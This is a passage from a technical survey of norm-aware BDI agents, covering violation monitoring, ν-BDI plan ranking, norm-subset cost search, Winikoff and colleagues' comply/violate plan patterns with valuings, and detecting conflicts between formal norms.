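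In the first step, a camera shows robot 1 moving from office a to b. The other two robots move through corridors without cameras. In the second step, a camera shows robot 3 leaving a. Since robot 3 started in e, the monitor can infer that it moved from e to a in the first step. Robot 1 occupied a at the start of that step, so robot 3 violated the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can determine which forbidden action took place.

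Robot 2 could only have moved from d to a or e. Both were occupied at the start, so either move violated the norm. This is a discovered violation, because the monitor can establish that a violation occurred but not which action caused it. Robot 2 went to a, but the monitor may record the move to e instead. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the less serious violation.

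The full version of their method searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits the evidence, and accepts an action only if it appears in all of them. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A faster, approximate version considers the possible actions of each agent separately. Criado and Such tested it in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected:

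| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | With reconstruction, in total | Part of that total only discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% | 4% |

Reconstruction is most useful when the cameras already provide a fair amount of evidence. At 60% coverage, it raised detection from 55% to 81%, about what the ordinary monitor achieved at 80% coverage. With no cameras, neither monitor detected anything. In separate simulations with randomly generated actions and norms, the full search detected on average 18% more violations than the approximate one.

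These inferences are sound only if the monitor's model of the environment is correct. If office d had a third exit that was missing from the map, robot 2 might have complied with the norm, but the monitor would still report a violation.

### When the agent and the monitor disagree

Suppose the robot hasn't received the message that a meeting has started in room 3. It vacuums the room and records no violation, because no prohibition is active in its belief base. A monitor connected to the booking system detects the violation because it has information the robot lacks. This is the reverse of the 70 mph camera example, where the driver has the extra information.

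The agent can also miss a violation when one of its actions fails. Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed, and their algorithm adds an action's expected effects to the agent's events as soon as the agent executes it. So if the robot vacuums the lobby with a blocked hose, it records its obligation to have the lobby clean as fulfilled. It may see the dirt a moment later and correct its belief about the floor, but it will not correct the record, because it no longer checks that norm. At eight o'clock the monitor finds the lobby dirty and detects the violation.

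Even with perfect information, the two may disagree because they use different definitions. In Alechina and colleagues' definition for monitors, the state that activates a prohibition counts, but a state in which the deadline has arrived does not. Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition does the opposite in both cases. For a prohibition on being in the classified room during the audit, the verdicts are:

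| What the robot does | Meneguzzi and colleagues | Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is inside when the audit begins, and leaves at the next step | No violation | Violation |
| Enters at the moment the audit ends | Violation | No violation |

Someone who builds both the agent and the monitor can give them the same definition, but an agent that moves between organisations may have to work with several definitions.

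The monitor's verdict determines whether the agent is sanctioned. Alechina and colleagues therefore argue that a norm-aware agent needs to know which norms the organisation enforces. If the speed limit is 60 but the camera cannot detect speeds below 70, a driver who cares only about fines can treat 70 as the limit, while one who accepts the limit for safety still has a reason to keep to 60.

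## Ranking plans by compliance instead of removing them

An agent that simulates its plans before acting can count how many norms each plan would fulfil and violate, and use the counts to rank the plans. Meneguzzi and colleagues built this idea into a 2015 architecture called ν-BDI. They argue that suppressing whole plans limits an agent's autonomy more than the norms require. A ν-BDI agent keeps its entire plan library, judges each plan instance separately, and can choose an instance that violates a norm if the alternatives are worse.

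### Norms that cover a range of values

Suppose painters close rooms 20 to 29. Without a way to express ranges, the building manager has to forbid the robot to enter any room at all, or write ten separate norms. In ν-BDI, one norm is enough, because its target can carry a constraint:

F enter(Room) ◦ {20 ≤ Room ≤ 29}

The small circle attaches the constraint to the action. A constraint consists of one or more comparisons, all of which must hold, and they can include arithmetic. The flood example uses this to define "nearby". Its second norm obliges an agent to send emergency services to a high-risk area X, once everyone has left it, from an area numbered one to three higher:

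⟨O deploy(Z, X) ◦ {X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3}, high_risk(X) ∧ clear(X), secured(X), o1⟩

The sign ∧ means "and". This is an abstract norm, a template from which the agent derives specific norms as its beliefs change. After each change, the agent looks for values of the variables that make the activation condition true. It creates a specific norm for each such combination, unless the expiration condition also holds or the agent already has an identical norm in force. It then removes the norms that have expired:

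active norms = (active norms ∪ newly activated norms) \ expired norms

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and the backslash means "without". When area 1 is high-risk and clear of people, the agent obtains this specific norm:

⟨O deploy(Z, 1) ◦ {2 ≤ Z ≤ 4}, secured(1), o1.1⟩

The activation condition has gone, because a specific norm is already active and can only expire.

Constraints also affect what counts as a conflict between norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that an obligation and a prohibition on the same action conflict if some value satisfies both constraints. By this test, an obligation to deploy from areas 2 to 4 conflicts with a prohibition on deploying from areas 4 to 6. But the agent can comply with both by deploying from area 3, which it will discover by comparing plan instances.

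### Scoring each plan instance

ν-BDI changes the ordinary decision cycle in two places. The agent updates its specific norms immediately after updating its beliefs. Then, when it has found the applicable plan instances, it simulates each one on a copy of its beliefs and calculates a score:

utility = base utility + *f* × *fw* − *v* × *vw*

The base utility is the value of achieving the goal with this plan instance. *f* is the number of norms the instance would fulfil, and *fw* is the weight of each fulfilment. *v* is the number of norms it would violate, and *vw* is the weight of each violation. The agent commits to the instance with the highest utility, and the rest of the cycle is unchanged.

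In the flood example, the agent has one plan for a medium flood level in a high-risk area X. The agent closes off X, moves the people there to an area Y, and then sends emergency services to X from an area Z. Neither Y nor Z may be high-risk, and Y must have a lower area number than Z. There are five areas, and only area 1 is high-risk. When the water there reaches a medium level, the agent can choose Y and Z from areas 2 to 5, which gives six plan instances.

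The simulation of each instance has three steps. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the prohibition on evacuating people to area 2. Evacuating area 1 leaves it clear, which activates the obligation to deploy from area 2, 3 or 4. Deploying emergency services secures area 1 and makes area 2 safe again, so both norms expire, and the agent can record each as fulfilled or violated. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the scores are:

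| Instance | Evacuates to | Deploys from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 3 | Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 4 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 5 | Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 6 | Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

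Only instance 4 satisfies both norms. The prohibition rules out area 2 as a destination, so Y must be at least 3. The obligation requires Z to be at most 4. Since Y must be lower than Z, the only remaining choice is Y = 3 and Z = 4. (Meneguzzi and colleagues' commentary attributes the deployment from area 5 to instance 2, but their table correctly assigns it to instance 3.)

### Filtering as a special case

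The same formula can produce a strict filter. If the base utility and the fulfilment weight are both 0, the score is −*v* × *vw*, so a negative score means the instance violates at least one norm. With a violation weight of 1, the six scores become −1, −1, −2, 0, −1 and −1. An agent that rejects negative scores keeps only instance 4.

The fulfilment weight has to be 0 because a fulfilment could otherwise cancel out a violation, as in instance 1 in the table. With the weight at 0, the score can only fall during the simulation, so a strict filter can stop at the first violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues also suggest a looser filter that allows a limited number of violations. A limit of one would reject only instance 3.

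The strict filter does not ensure that the agent fulfils its obligations. Suppose a second plan evacuates people to area 3 but does not deploy emergency services. When this plan ends, the obligation to deploy emergency services is still in force, so the agent records no violation and the plan passes with a score of 0. The agent needs a positive fulfilment weight to prefer a plan that also deploys them.

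Ranking has the opposite weakness, because the agent takes the best available instance even if its score is negative. If instance 3 were the only applicable instance, the agent would violate both norms. To let the agent refuse, the programmer has to set a minimum score or add a plan that does nothing.

### When a violating plan wins

Instance 4 in the table has the most fulfilments and the fewest violations, so no choice of positive weights can rank a violating instance above it. A violating instance can rank first only if it has a higher base utility.

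The flood example contains a good reason for such a difference. The agent's beliefs mention only one emergency worker, Lee, in area 3. The published scores make sense only if areas 4 and 5 also have workers. If Lee is the only one, `deploy(4, 1)` moves nobody and changes nothing under Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition of an action's effects. Instance 4 still fulfils the obligation because it contains the required action, but area 1 gets no help. Only instance 1 sends Lee, but it evacuates people to area 2, which is unsafe.

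With a base utility of 0, the agent would still choose instance 4. Its score would drop to 1, because the prohibition would no longer expire during the plan and so would not count as fulfilled, but every other instance would score 0 or less. Now suppose the programmer gives an instance a base utility of 3 if it actually secures area 1. With a fulfilment weight of 1, the choice depends on the violation weight:

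| Violation weight | Utility of instance 1 | Utility of instance 4 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 1 | Instance 1 |
| 3 | 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 | 1 | Either |
| 5 | 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 | 1 | Instance 4 |

The agent violates the prohibition if securing area 1 is worth more than the penalty. The published base utility function receives only the steps of a plan. The programmer would also have to give it the simulated beliefs, because the steps alone don't show whether there was anyone to deploy.

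Meneguzzi and colleagues want agents to be able to make this kind of exception. For example, a rescue vehicle that normally obeys rules about altitude or right of way may break them to reach a critically ill survivor. But making good exceptions depends on having accurate utilities, and Winikoff and colleagues note that ν-BDI takes these as known.

### What equal weights hide

Instances 1 and 5 both score 0 in the original table, although instance 1 takes people to an unsafe area and instance 5 takes them to a safe one but sends help from slightly too far away. Each fulfils one norm and violates the other, so changing *fw* or *vw* cannot give them different scores. If area 4 became unavailable, these two instances would tie for the highest score, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the safe evacuation.

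Giving each norm its own weight solves this problem. If the prohibition has weight 10 and the obligation weight 1, instance 1 scores 1 − 10 = −9 and instance 5 scores 10 − 1 = 9. Meneguzzi and colleagues use the same weights for every norm only for simplicity, and the general form of their formula allows different ones.

Equal weights also make the score depend on how the norms are written. A robot that enters all of rooms 20 to 29 commits one violation if a single norm closes them all, but ten if each room is closed by its own norm. The agent records only the first violation of each norm, so breaking the same norm again doesn't change the score.

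Rewarding fulfilled prohibitions could let an agent raise its score by creating a hazard, obeying the resulting prohibition and then removing the hazard. Under instance 4, the plan earns a point for not evacuating people to area 2, but area 2 became unsafe only because the plan isolated area 1. A plan that never made area 2 unsafe would not earn this point. The programmer can remove this incentive by giving no reward for fulfilled prohibitions.

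The same difficulty arises when violating one norm activates another, such as an obligation to pay a fine. With equal weights, paying the fine fully cancels the violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues propose giving such repairs a small positive utility, which would rank a repaired violation above an unrepaired one but below compliance. This too requires different weights for different norms.

### Choosing which norms to obey

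Four of the five designers of ν-BDI had already published a method in 2011 that allows norms to differ in importance. *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues) uses a cost function that takes two sets, the norms an agent obeys at a given action and the norms it breaks. A programmer can therefore assign a separate value to any norm or combination of norms.

Their norms restrict how an agent performs an action if it performs it at all. In one example, an agent establishes a refugee camp by gathering intelligence about a site, having it cleared, and building the camp and roads. It can clear the site itself or pay another organisation to do so. One norm is:

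O selfClear(X, Y) ◦ {X ≤ 8, Y = 2}

The site must have these coordinates if the agent clears it itself, but the norm does not apply if the agent pays someone else to do it. An obligation of this kind therefore limits the agent's choices without giving it a reason to clear anything, whereas the obligation in the flood example requires a deployment. Oren and colleagues also include permissions, as exceptions to other norms. An agent may have permission to build further away than usual, but using that permission can have drawbacks, such as a loss of trust.

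The two methods also differ in when the agent chooses values for a plan's variables. A ν-BDI agent compares complete plan instances, while Oren and colleagues' agent leaves the variables open and narrows their possible values as it works through the plan. At each action, it considers every subset of the applicable norms it could obey. It adds the constraints of the subset's obligations, and the negated constraints of its prohibitions, to the constraints it has already accepted. If no variable values satisfy them all, it discards the subset. Otherwise, it adds the value of obeying these norms and breaking the others to the plan's total, and continues from the partial plan with the highest total so far.

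Strict compliance is a special case here too. The programmer can enforce it by changing one line of the algorithm so that the agent considers only the full set of applicable norms instead of every subset.

Oren and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated grid where an agent clears bombs. The agent earns 10 for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 100 for causing an explosion too close to itself and 1 for entering a square with a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surround it, the strictly compliant agent never moves. The other agent enters one of the dangerous squares, explodes the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away, and gains 9 overall.

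The two agents behaved differently only in this kind of situation and in similar traps at the edges and corners of the grid, so on randomly generated grids the agent that could violate norms performed only slightly better. Oren and colleagues give no figures for the difference. The result depends mainly on how often a compliant agent gets trapped, so it is little evidence of the value of violating norms elsewhere.

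### How much computation ranking takes

Both agents in the bomb test took about 13 seconds to select an action on a 2.4 GHz computer. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially. With eight applicable norms, for example, a single action has 256 subsets to consider. Oren and colleagues describe the search as "anytime", meaning the agent can interrupt it and use the best plan found so far. But their pseudocode exits as soon as it selects a complete plan, even if an unfinished plan could still earn a larger reward. A programmer has to remove that exit for the search to keep improving its answer.

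An early version of ν-BDI used a cheaper method. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI* (2012), have the agent label each step of its plans with constraints from the norms in force. The agent can then select the first plan instance that satisfies all the labels, which is a strict filter, or rank the instances by utility. Labelling takes time proportional to:

number of plans × steps in the longest plan × number of specific norms

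Checking 200 plans of up to 10 steps against 20 norms takes at most 40,000 checks. But the labels do not cover norms that a plan itself will activate, such as the prohibition on evacuating people to area 2.

The published rule for labelling prohibitions also contains a logical error. If a norm forbids evacuation to areas 3 to 5, the destination must be below 3 or above 5. The rule reverses each comparison separately and requires both results to hold, so the destination would have to be both below 3 and above 5. No area meets this condition, so the agent would reject every instance of the plan, as it would under whole-plan suppression.

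The 2015 design replaced labelling with simulation, and Meneguzzi and colleagues say it requires very little computation. However, the appendix to their preprint contains no complexity bound. In it, they argue that plan selection always terminates, assume a linear-time method for matching expressions, and leave a detailed analysis to future work. They also cite empirical testing to support their claim about computation, but the preprint includes no running times or other test results.

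The amount of work depends heavily on the number of plan instances. The flood plan has six instances because there are four areas to choose from. With 20 areas, it would have 190, and the agent would have to simulate up to three steps for each and update its norms after every step. This may still be fast enough, but there are no measurements to show it.

### How far ahead the agent looks

A ν-BDI agent looks ahead only to the end of the plan it is considering, so short plans give it little warning of norm violations. Hübner, Yan and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (2026), describe an agent that simulates its whole course of action before committing to a goal. If its preferred course would violate a norm, the agent searches for other combinations of its existing plans. It rejects any that violate a norm, ranks the rest by how little they depart from its preferences,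 and selects the highest-ranked. If no combination complies, it drops the goal.

The test used a grid with a traffic zone that closed after step 10. The agent's usual route would have taken it through the zone too late. The agent found a route that crossed part of the zone and left before the closure, which was shorter than going all the way round. Simulating the preferred course takes linear time, but searching for alternatives can take exponential time.

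Looking further ahead does not give an agent new ways to comply. Winikoff and colleagues point out that ν-BDI cannot add steps to a plan in response to a norm. If a commuter agent's plan for taking the train does not include buying a ticket, the agent can give that plan a lower score, but it cannot add the purchase.

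## Writing compliance and violation as alternative plans

In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues published a method that lets a commuter agent add a ticket purchase to its journey. The programmer turns each norm into a goal with three plans: one for complying, one for violating, and one for when the norm does not apply to the agent. Buying the ticket is a step in the complying plan. When an ordinary plan reaches the point where the norm matters, it posts the norm's goal, and the agent chooses among the three plans as it would for any other goal.

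The agent therefore violates a norm by choosing a plan explicitly identified as a violation, so it can recognise the violation without simulating anything. The method also runs on existing, unmodified BDI platforms because it adds only ordinary plans, beliefs and conditions.

### Translating the norm

In the running example, an agent has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. If it takes public transport, the ticket rule applies. The programmer uses each part of this norm differently:

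| Part of the norm | Ticket example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Who it addresses | Passengers | Context condition of the complying and violating plans |
| "Must" or "must not" | Must | Determines which pattern of plans to write |
| Aim | Have a valid ticket | Body of a plan |
| Condition | When riding public transport | Shows where ordinary plans should post the norm's goal |
| "Or else" | Pay a fine | Cost of the violating plan |

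The two patterns mirror each other. A ban on phone calls during the ride illustrates "must not":

| Plan | Must buy a ticket | Must not make phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | Do nothing | Make the call |
| Comply | Buy the ticket | Do nothing |
| Norm does not apply | Do nothing | Make the call |

The ticket norm requires a state, having a valid ticket, but the published example treats it as the action of buying one. An agent with a monthly pass would therefore buy another ticket to comply and count its price when deciding how to travel. A programmer can avoid this by adding a plan that costs nothing and applies when the agent already has a ticket.

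### Linking it to ordinary plans

The resulting Jason code looks roughly like this, with some names changed and the plans for walking and ride-sharing left out:

```
+!go_to_work : have(car) & best(work, drive) <- !drive.
+!go_to_work : best(work, train) <-
    !norm1; !goto(station); !board(train); !wait(arrived); !disembark.

+!norm1 : passenger & best(ticket, violate)    <- true.
+!norm1 : passenger & best(ticket, comply)     <- !buy_ticket.
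+!norm1 : not passenger & best(ticket, exempt) <- true.
```

The subgoal `!norm1` links the train plan to the norm. The body `true` does nothing, and the `best` conditions test whether the agent prefers any other plan.

A link has to come at a point in the plan where the agent can still comply. If passengers can buy tickets online, `!norm1` can come first in the train plan, as it does here. If only the station sells them, the link has to come after `!goto(station)`. For a forbidden action, the programmer replaces every occurrence in the ordinary plans with the norm's goal, so the agent can perform the action only through one of the norm's plans.

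None of the three plans checks the norm's condition. Winikoff and colleagues rely on the link's position to ensure that the condition holds. This works for the ticket because `!norm1` is inside a plan for riding the train, but it works less well for phone calls, because the agent might use the same plan to call a client from the train and from its desk. In one version of the published code, whether someone is a paying passenger depends only on age and time of day, so an adult at a desk still counts as a passenger and could make the call only by choosing the violating plan. The programmer would have to add a test for being on the train.

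### Valuings and preferences

The agent chooses among plans by comparing their valuings, which are short descriptions of what each option costs or brings. The term comes from Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour, where a valuing shows that someone likes or dislikes an action or its outcome. The example uses these:

| Option | Speed | Cost | Other valuings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Slow | 0 | Sustainable |
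| Use ride-sharing | Fast | 3 | |
| Drive | Fast | 2 | |
| Take public transport | Medium | None of its own | Sustainable |
| Comply with the ticket norm | | 1 | Spending on a public good |
| Violate the ticket norm | | 1.5 | Loss of reputation |

The value 1.5 is the expected fine, an estimate that combines the size of the fine with the likelihood of paying it. Winikoff and colleagues avoid saying that the agent multiplies the two, because people tend not to do so.

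The programmer then writes preferences between valuings. An option *p* is best if the agent prefers no other applicable option *p′* for the same goal:

best(*p*) ≡ ¬∃*p′* : pref(val(*p′*), val(*p*))

Here val(*p*) is the valuing of *p*, and pref(*v*₁, *v*₂) means that the agent prefers *v*₁ to *v*₂. The only restriction is that preferences must not form a cycle, which guarantees that at least one applicable option is best. The programmer does not have to rank every pair or reduce the options to numerical utilities, which ν-BDI requires. If several options are best, the platform picks one in its usual way.

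The commuter prefers faster options, and the cheaper of two equally fast ones. If it values sustainability, it counts a sustainable option as one step faster. It also multiplies the cost of public goods by a factor below 1 if it values such spending, and by a factor of 1 or more if it does not.

Because `best` is part of each plan's context condition, the agent discards the less preferred plans while finding the applicable ones, so the programmer doesn't have to change the selection function. The agent does need beliefs that record each plan's goal, context condition and valuing. A program can generate the beliefs about goals and context conditions from the plan library before the agent starts.

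### When the agent buys a ticket

Suppose the agent values sustainability, lives too far away to walk and has no car. Public transport now counts as fast, the same as ride-sharing, and is cheaper. The agent takes the train plan and posts `!norm1`. It buys a ticket if:

ticket price × public-good factor < expected fine

With a ticket price of 1 and an expected fine of 1.5, the results are:

| Public-good factor | Ticket counts as | Expected fine | Choice |
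|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Buy a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Buy a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Ride without one |

The published evaluation includes the factors 0.5 and 2. An agent rides without a ticket only if its factor is above 1.5, which means that it minds paying for public transport considerably more than paying for anything else. Winikoff and colleagues describe this agent as one that does not value spending on public goods, but an indifferent agent, with a factor of 1, still buys a ticket.

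In this example, the agent also complies only because of the fine. If it expected no fine, buying a ticket would still cost 0.5 more than riding without one, even with a factor of 0.5. The valuing "loss of reputation" has no effect, because the published preferences compare only speed and cost. So none of these commuters has internalised the ticket norm. To make an agent pay even when nobody is checking, a programmer can add a preference for complying over violating, whatever the costs.

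### How a ticket can lead to driving

The norm's costs also affect the choice between the train and the car, because the plan that contains a link adds the valuings of the norm's goal to its own. Winikoff and colleagues call this valuing propagation.

The norm's goal has several plans with different costs, and Winikoff and colleagues do not give a formal rule for combining those costs. They do say that a commuter who values sustainability drives if driving costs less than both the adjusted ticket price and the expected fine. This amounts to adding the lower of those two amounts to the cost of the train plan.

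At its normal cost of 2, driving loses to the train for all the factors above. The published case therefore gives driving a lower cost and uses a factor of 1. With an invented driving cost of 0.8, the choices would be:

| Agent | Cost of the train | Cost of driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the norm | 0 | 0.8 | Train, without a ticket |
| Factor 0.5 | 0.5, for the ticket | 0.8 | Train, with a ticket |
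| Factor 1 | 1, for the ticket | 0.8 | Drive |
| Factor 2 | 1.5, for the expected fine | 0.8 | Drive |

A heavier sanction can therefore reduce violations without increasing ticket sales. If the expected fine were 0.6, the agent with factor 2 would ride without a ticket. Raising the fine to 1.5 makes this agent drive, but no higher fine would make it buy a ticket, because driving remains cheaper than buying one.

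The agent considers the ticket when it chooses the train and again when it reaches `!norm1`. If tickets are on sale at the station and the agent sees inspectors when it arrives, it can still decide to buy one. To allow this, the programmer has to update the expected fine when the agent's beliefs about inspections change.

### Value-based plan selection

Two of the method's four designers had worked on a related one almost a decade earlier. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, describe a care robot that chooses meals for an elderly person according to that person's values. Each plan carries numbers for its effects on desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The robot chooses the combination of plans that minimises:

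Σ sal(*v*, *g*) × max(T(*v*) − S(*v*), 0)²

The sum runs over the values *v*. T(*v*) is the target level for *v*, S(*v*) is its level after the plans take effect, and sal(*v*, *g*) is how much *v* matters for goal *g*. Values above their targets add nothing, and large shortfalls count disproportionately.

In one published situation, all four targets are 100 and all four values matter equally. The current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Pizza from a local shop changes them by +20, −3, −20 and +8.5, and a frozen meal changes them by +10, +10, −7 and +15. The totals are:

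- **Pizza:** 0 + 53² + 40² + 71.5² ≈ 9,521
- **Frozen meal:** 0 + 40² + 27² + 65² = 6,554

The formula ranks the frozen meal above pizza, although the paper reports pizza as the best choice. The frozen meal does better on all three values that are below their targets, so the robot could prefer pizza only if desire were also below its target.

Cranefield and colleagues use an external constraint solver to choose plans for the main goal and all its subgoals together, so the robot can take into account that choosing the local pizza shop makes it possible to walk there. The solver took about 0.23 seconds for the meal example. In the ticket method, the agent makes one choice at a time and learns about later drawbacks only through valuing propagation. But it needs no solver and can use descriptions such as "fast" without turning them into scores.

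The care robot's priorities also shift as its values fall below their targets or recover. A commuter agent built this way might buy a ticket on Monday and travel without one on Friday, when money is short. An agent with the fixed public-good factor from the ticket example makes the same choice every time unless the costs change.

Valuings can also help an agent explain itself. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues summarise two surveys in which people ranked possible explanations of an agent's behaviour. In the second, people tended to rank explanations higher when they mentioned valuings, and valuings were more strongly associated with the rankings than beliefs, desires or links between actions were. Neither survey's scenario involved norms, but a commuter agent could use the same technique to explain that it walked to avoid a fine for travelling without a ticket. Winikoff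 and colleagues list such explanations as future work.

### One scenario and four modifications

The evaluation consists of the commuting scenario, which Winikoff and colleagues implemented in full, and four modifications to it. The original scenario shows that the agent can add a step to comply, violate the norm knowingly, or change its means of transport. The modifications test how much code a programmer has to change:

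- **Exemptions.** Children under five travel free, as do people of 65 and over outside peak hours. The programmer changes only the definition of a paying passenger.
- **Concession tickets.** Some passengers can buy a cheaper ticket if they carry proof that they are entitled to it. The programmer adds a norm with four plans, extends the link and excludes these passengers from the original norm.
- **Places to buy a ticket.** The programmer moves the link.
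- **Plan failure.** The agent may work from home, subject to norms such as a limit of three days a week. If its journey to the office fails and it is late for a meeting, it works from home even though this violates a norm.

The concession norm has four plans because there are two ways to violate it. A passenger can travel without a ticket, or buy a concession ticket but leave the card at home. The second violation might bring a smaller expected fine, so the agent can distinguish between minor and more serious violations of the same norm.

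The failure example works because lateness changes the agent's preferences. Suppose instead that the car breaks down while the agent still believes it has a car. Driving remains the best plan, so the `best` conditions make every less preferred plan inapplicable, and the agent will choose the car again if it retries. The programmer has to record the failure as a belief that affects the choice. Cranefield and colleagues handle the same problem by having the robot retry a failed goal without the solver's recommendation.

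These examples show that the method can produce the intended behaviour and that a programmer can adapt a small program without rewriting it. For a goal with *n* plans, the `best` conditions can require up to *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, which is 12 for the four ways to travel and 380 for a goal with 20 plans. Winikoff and colleagues report no running times, but they propose building a larger system to measure the overhead, possibly a simulation of the COVID-19 crisis.

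Winikoff and colleagues describe the same method and scenario in a three-page version for AAMAS 2026, the main conference on autonomous agents. They add no experiments or measurements and refer readers to the full paper for details.

### Links placed by hand and norms known in advance

The programmer has to find every place where a norm matters. If another plan takes the train to visit a client and the programmer forgets to link it, the agent will ride without a ticket and not know that it is violating a norm. A program can search the plans for forbidden actions, but it is harder to find where an obligation applies, since the code may not specify that boarding a train counts as "riding public transport". Winikoff and colleagues say that a program could find these places if it knew the effects of the agent's actions, but they doubt that describing those effects would be worth the work.

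The norms also have to be known before the agent starts. The agent can handle changing circumstances while it runs, such as when peak hours begin and an older passenger needs a ticket, but a completely new norm requires new plans. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 agent, by contrast, installs plans for a norm when it accepts that norm.

Jason might allow something similar. Winikoff and colleagues' own implementation uses a separate plan instead of putting `!norm1` into the train plan. This separate plan interrupts the journey when the agent is about to go to the station, posts the norm's goal, and then resumes the journey. An agent could add such a plan while running, along with the norm's three plans and their valuings, without changing its existing plans. But someone would still have to estimate the fine and decide where to interrupt the journey.

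### Forbidden states

The method has no general way to handle a prohibition on a state. The agent would need to know whether a plan will lead to that state before choosing the plan, and ordinary BDI platforms do not look ahead. Winikoff and colleagues' workaround of forbidding the action that leads to the state gives the same result in the simplest case but not in others:

| What the agent does | Ban on being aboard without a valid ticket | Ban on boarding without a valid ticket |
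|---|---|---|
| Boards without a ticket | Violated | Violated |
| Boards with a ticket and gives it away during the ride | Violated | Not violated |
| Boards with a ticket that expires during the ride | Violated | Not violated |

The programmer can deal with the gift by also forbidding passengers to give away their tickets during the ride. The expired ticket is harder because the agent violates the original norm by staying in its seat, so there is no action to forbid. This case needs an obligation to buy another ticket or get off before the first one expires. The method can represent this obligation, but the programmer has to foresee the problem and place a link at the right point in the journey.

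The workaround is therefore reliable if the state can arise only through a few known actions by the agent. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) studies the general relationship between norms about actions and norms about states, using a formal model of how actions change one state into another.

A full solution would have to let the agent look ahead to some extent. Winikoff and colleagues suggest adding a planner to the BDI platform, or attaching to each plan a summary of its actions' effects. With such summaries, the agent could reject some plans that lead to a forbidden state without simulating them step by step. Both options require the programmer to describe what the agent's actions do, the same extra work that made Winikoff and colleagues doubt the value of finding links automatically.

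## Assumptions about norms, actions and the agent's knowledge

Methods that filter, adopt or rank depend on information that somebody else supplies, such as formal norms, descriptions of actions, and estimates of time and cost. Errors in this information can lead an agent to break a norm it is trying to obey.

### Norms written as formulas

All these methods need norms written in a formal language that uses the agent's vocabulary, but people rarely write rules that way. For example, a caretaker's note might say "Please keep the lobby presentable while the delegation is here." Before the robot can use it, someone has to decide that "presentable" means `clean(lobby)` and which events mark the start and end of the visit.

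The agent in Tufiş and Ganascia's *Normative rational agents* treats the sender of any message about a norm as a trusted authority. The paper illustrates its design with John McCarthy's short story "The Robot and the Baby", in which a household robot called R781 tells a neglectful mother that her son Travis needs love. She snaps that the robot should love him itself. In the model, R781 records this as an obligation to love Travis, with no activation or expiration condition. A person might have heard only exasperation, but the agent can't consider that possibility because it trusts the sender.

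Language models could do some of the translation. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents them as an alternative to encoding norms in logic by hand, and tests how well they judge compliance in stories told through text and images. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in basic inferences, such as from "you must do this" to "you may do this", though newer models may do better. Neither paper tests BDI agents that use language models.

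### Norms that expire only once

In the 2009 method, a norm is permanently removed once it expires. An obligation can trigger the same goal every morning until Christmas, but a ban on vacuuming during meetings would be removed after the first meeting, and the building manager would have to send the ban again before the next one.

The abstract norms that Meneguzzi and colleagues use in ν-BDI remove this limit, but they require an update after every change in the agent's beliefs.

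### Detecting a conflict between norms

Two norms can each be clear but impossible to obey together. Suppose the manager obliges the robot to vacuum room 3 by noon, but vacuuming there is forbidden until one o'clock because of a meeting. Under the 2009 method, the outcome would happen to depend on which norm arrived first. If the robot accepts the obligation first, then when the ban arrives it searches its plan library, finds `vacuum(room3)` in the plan that carries out the obligation, and suppresses that plan. If the ban is already active when the obligation arrives, the robot has already finished that search, so it adds the new plan and vacuums during the meeting.

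Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, detect such conflicts before anyone acts. Their main tool is unification, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. In one example, two norms concern placing sensor s1 at a grid position (X, Y):

O deploy(s1, X, Y) ◦ {10 ≤ X ≤ 50, 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45}

F deploy(s1, X, Y) ◦ {5 ≤ X ≤ 60, 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40}

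The norms conflict if they pass three tests:

1. Their agents, roles and actions unify. Here both norms concern deploying s1, and they apply to any agent in any role.
2. Some values satisfy both sets of constraints. Here these are the positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40. (The paper misprints the upper limit for X as 60.)
3. The periods in which they are in force overlap.

### Resolving it by shrinking a norm

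Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve the conflict by "curtailing" one norm so that it no longer covers the shared values. Suppose the prohibition has to give way. A position lies outside the obligation's area if it breaks at least one of the obligation's four limits. The program therefore makes four copies of the prohibition and adds the opposite of one limit to each:

| Added to the prohibition | What the copy still forbids |
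|---|---|
| X < 10 | X from 5 up to 10, Y from 15 to 40 |
| X > 50 | X above 50 up to 60, Y from 15 to 40 |
| Y < 5 | Nothing |
| Y > 45 | Nothing |

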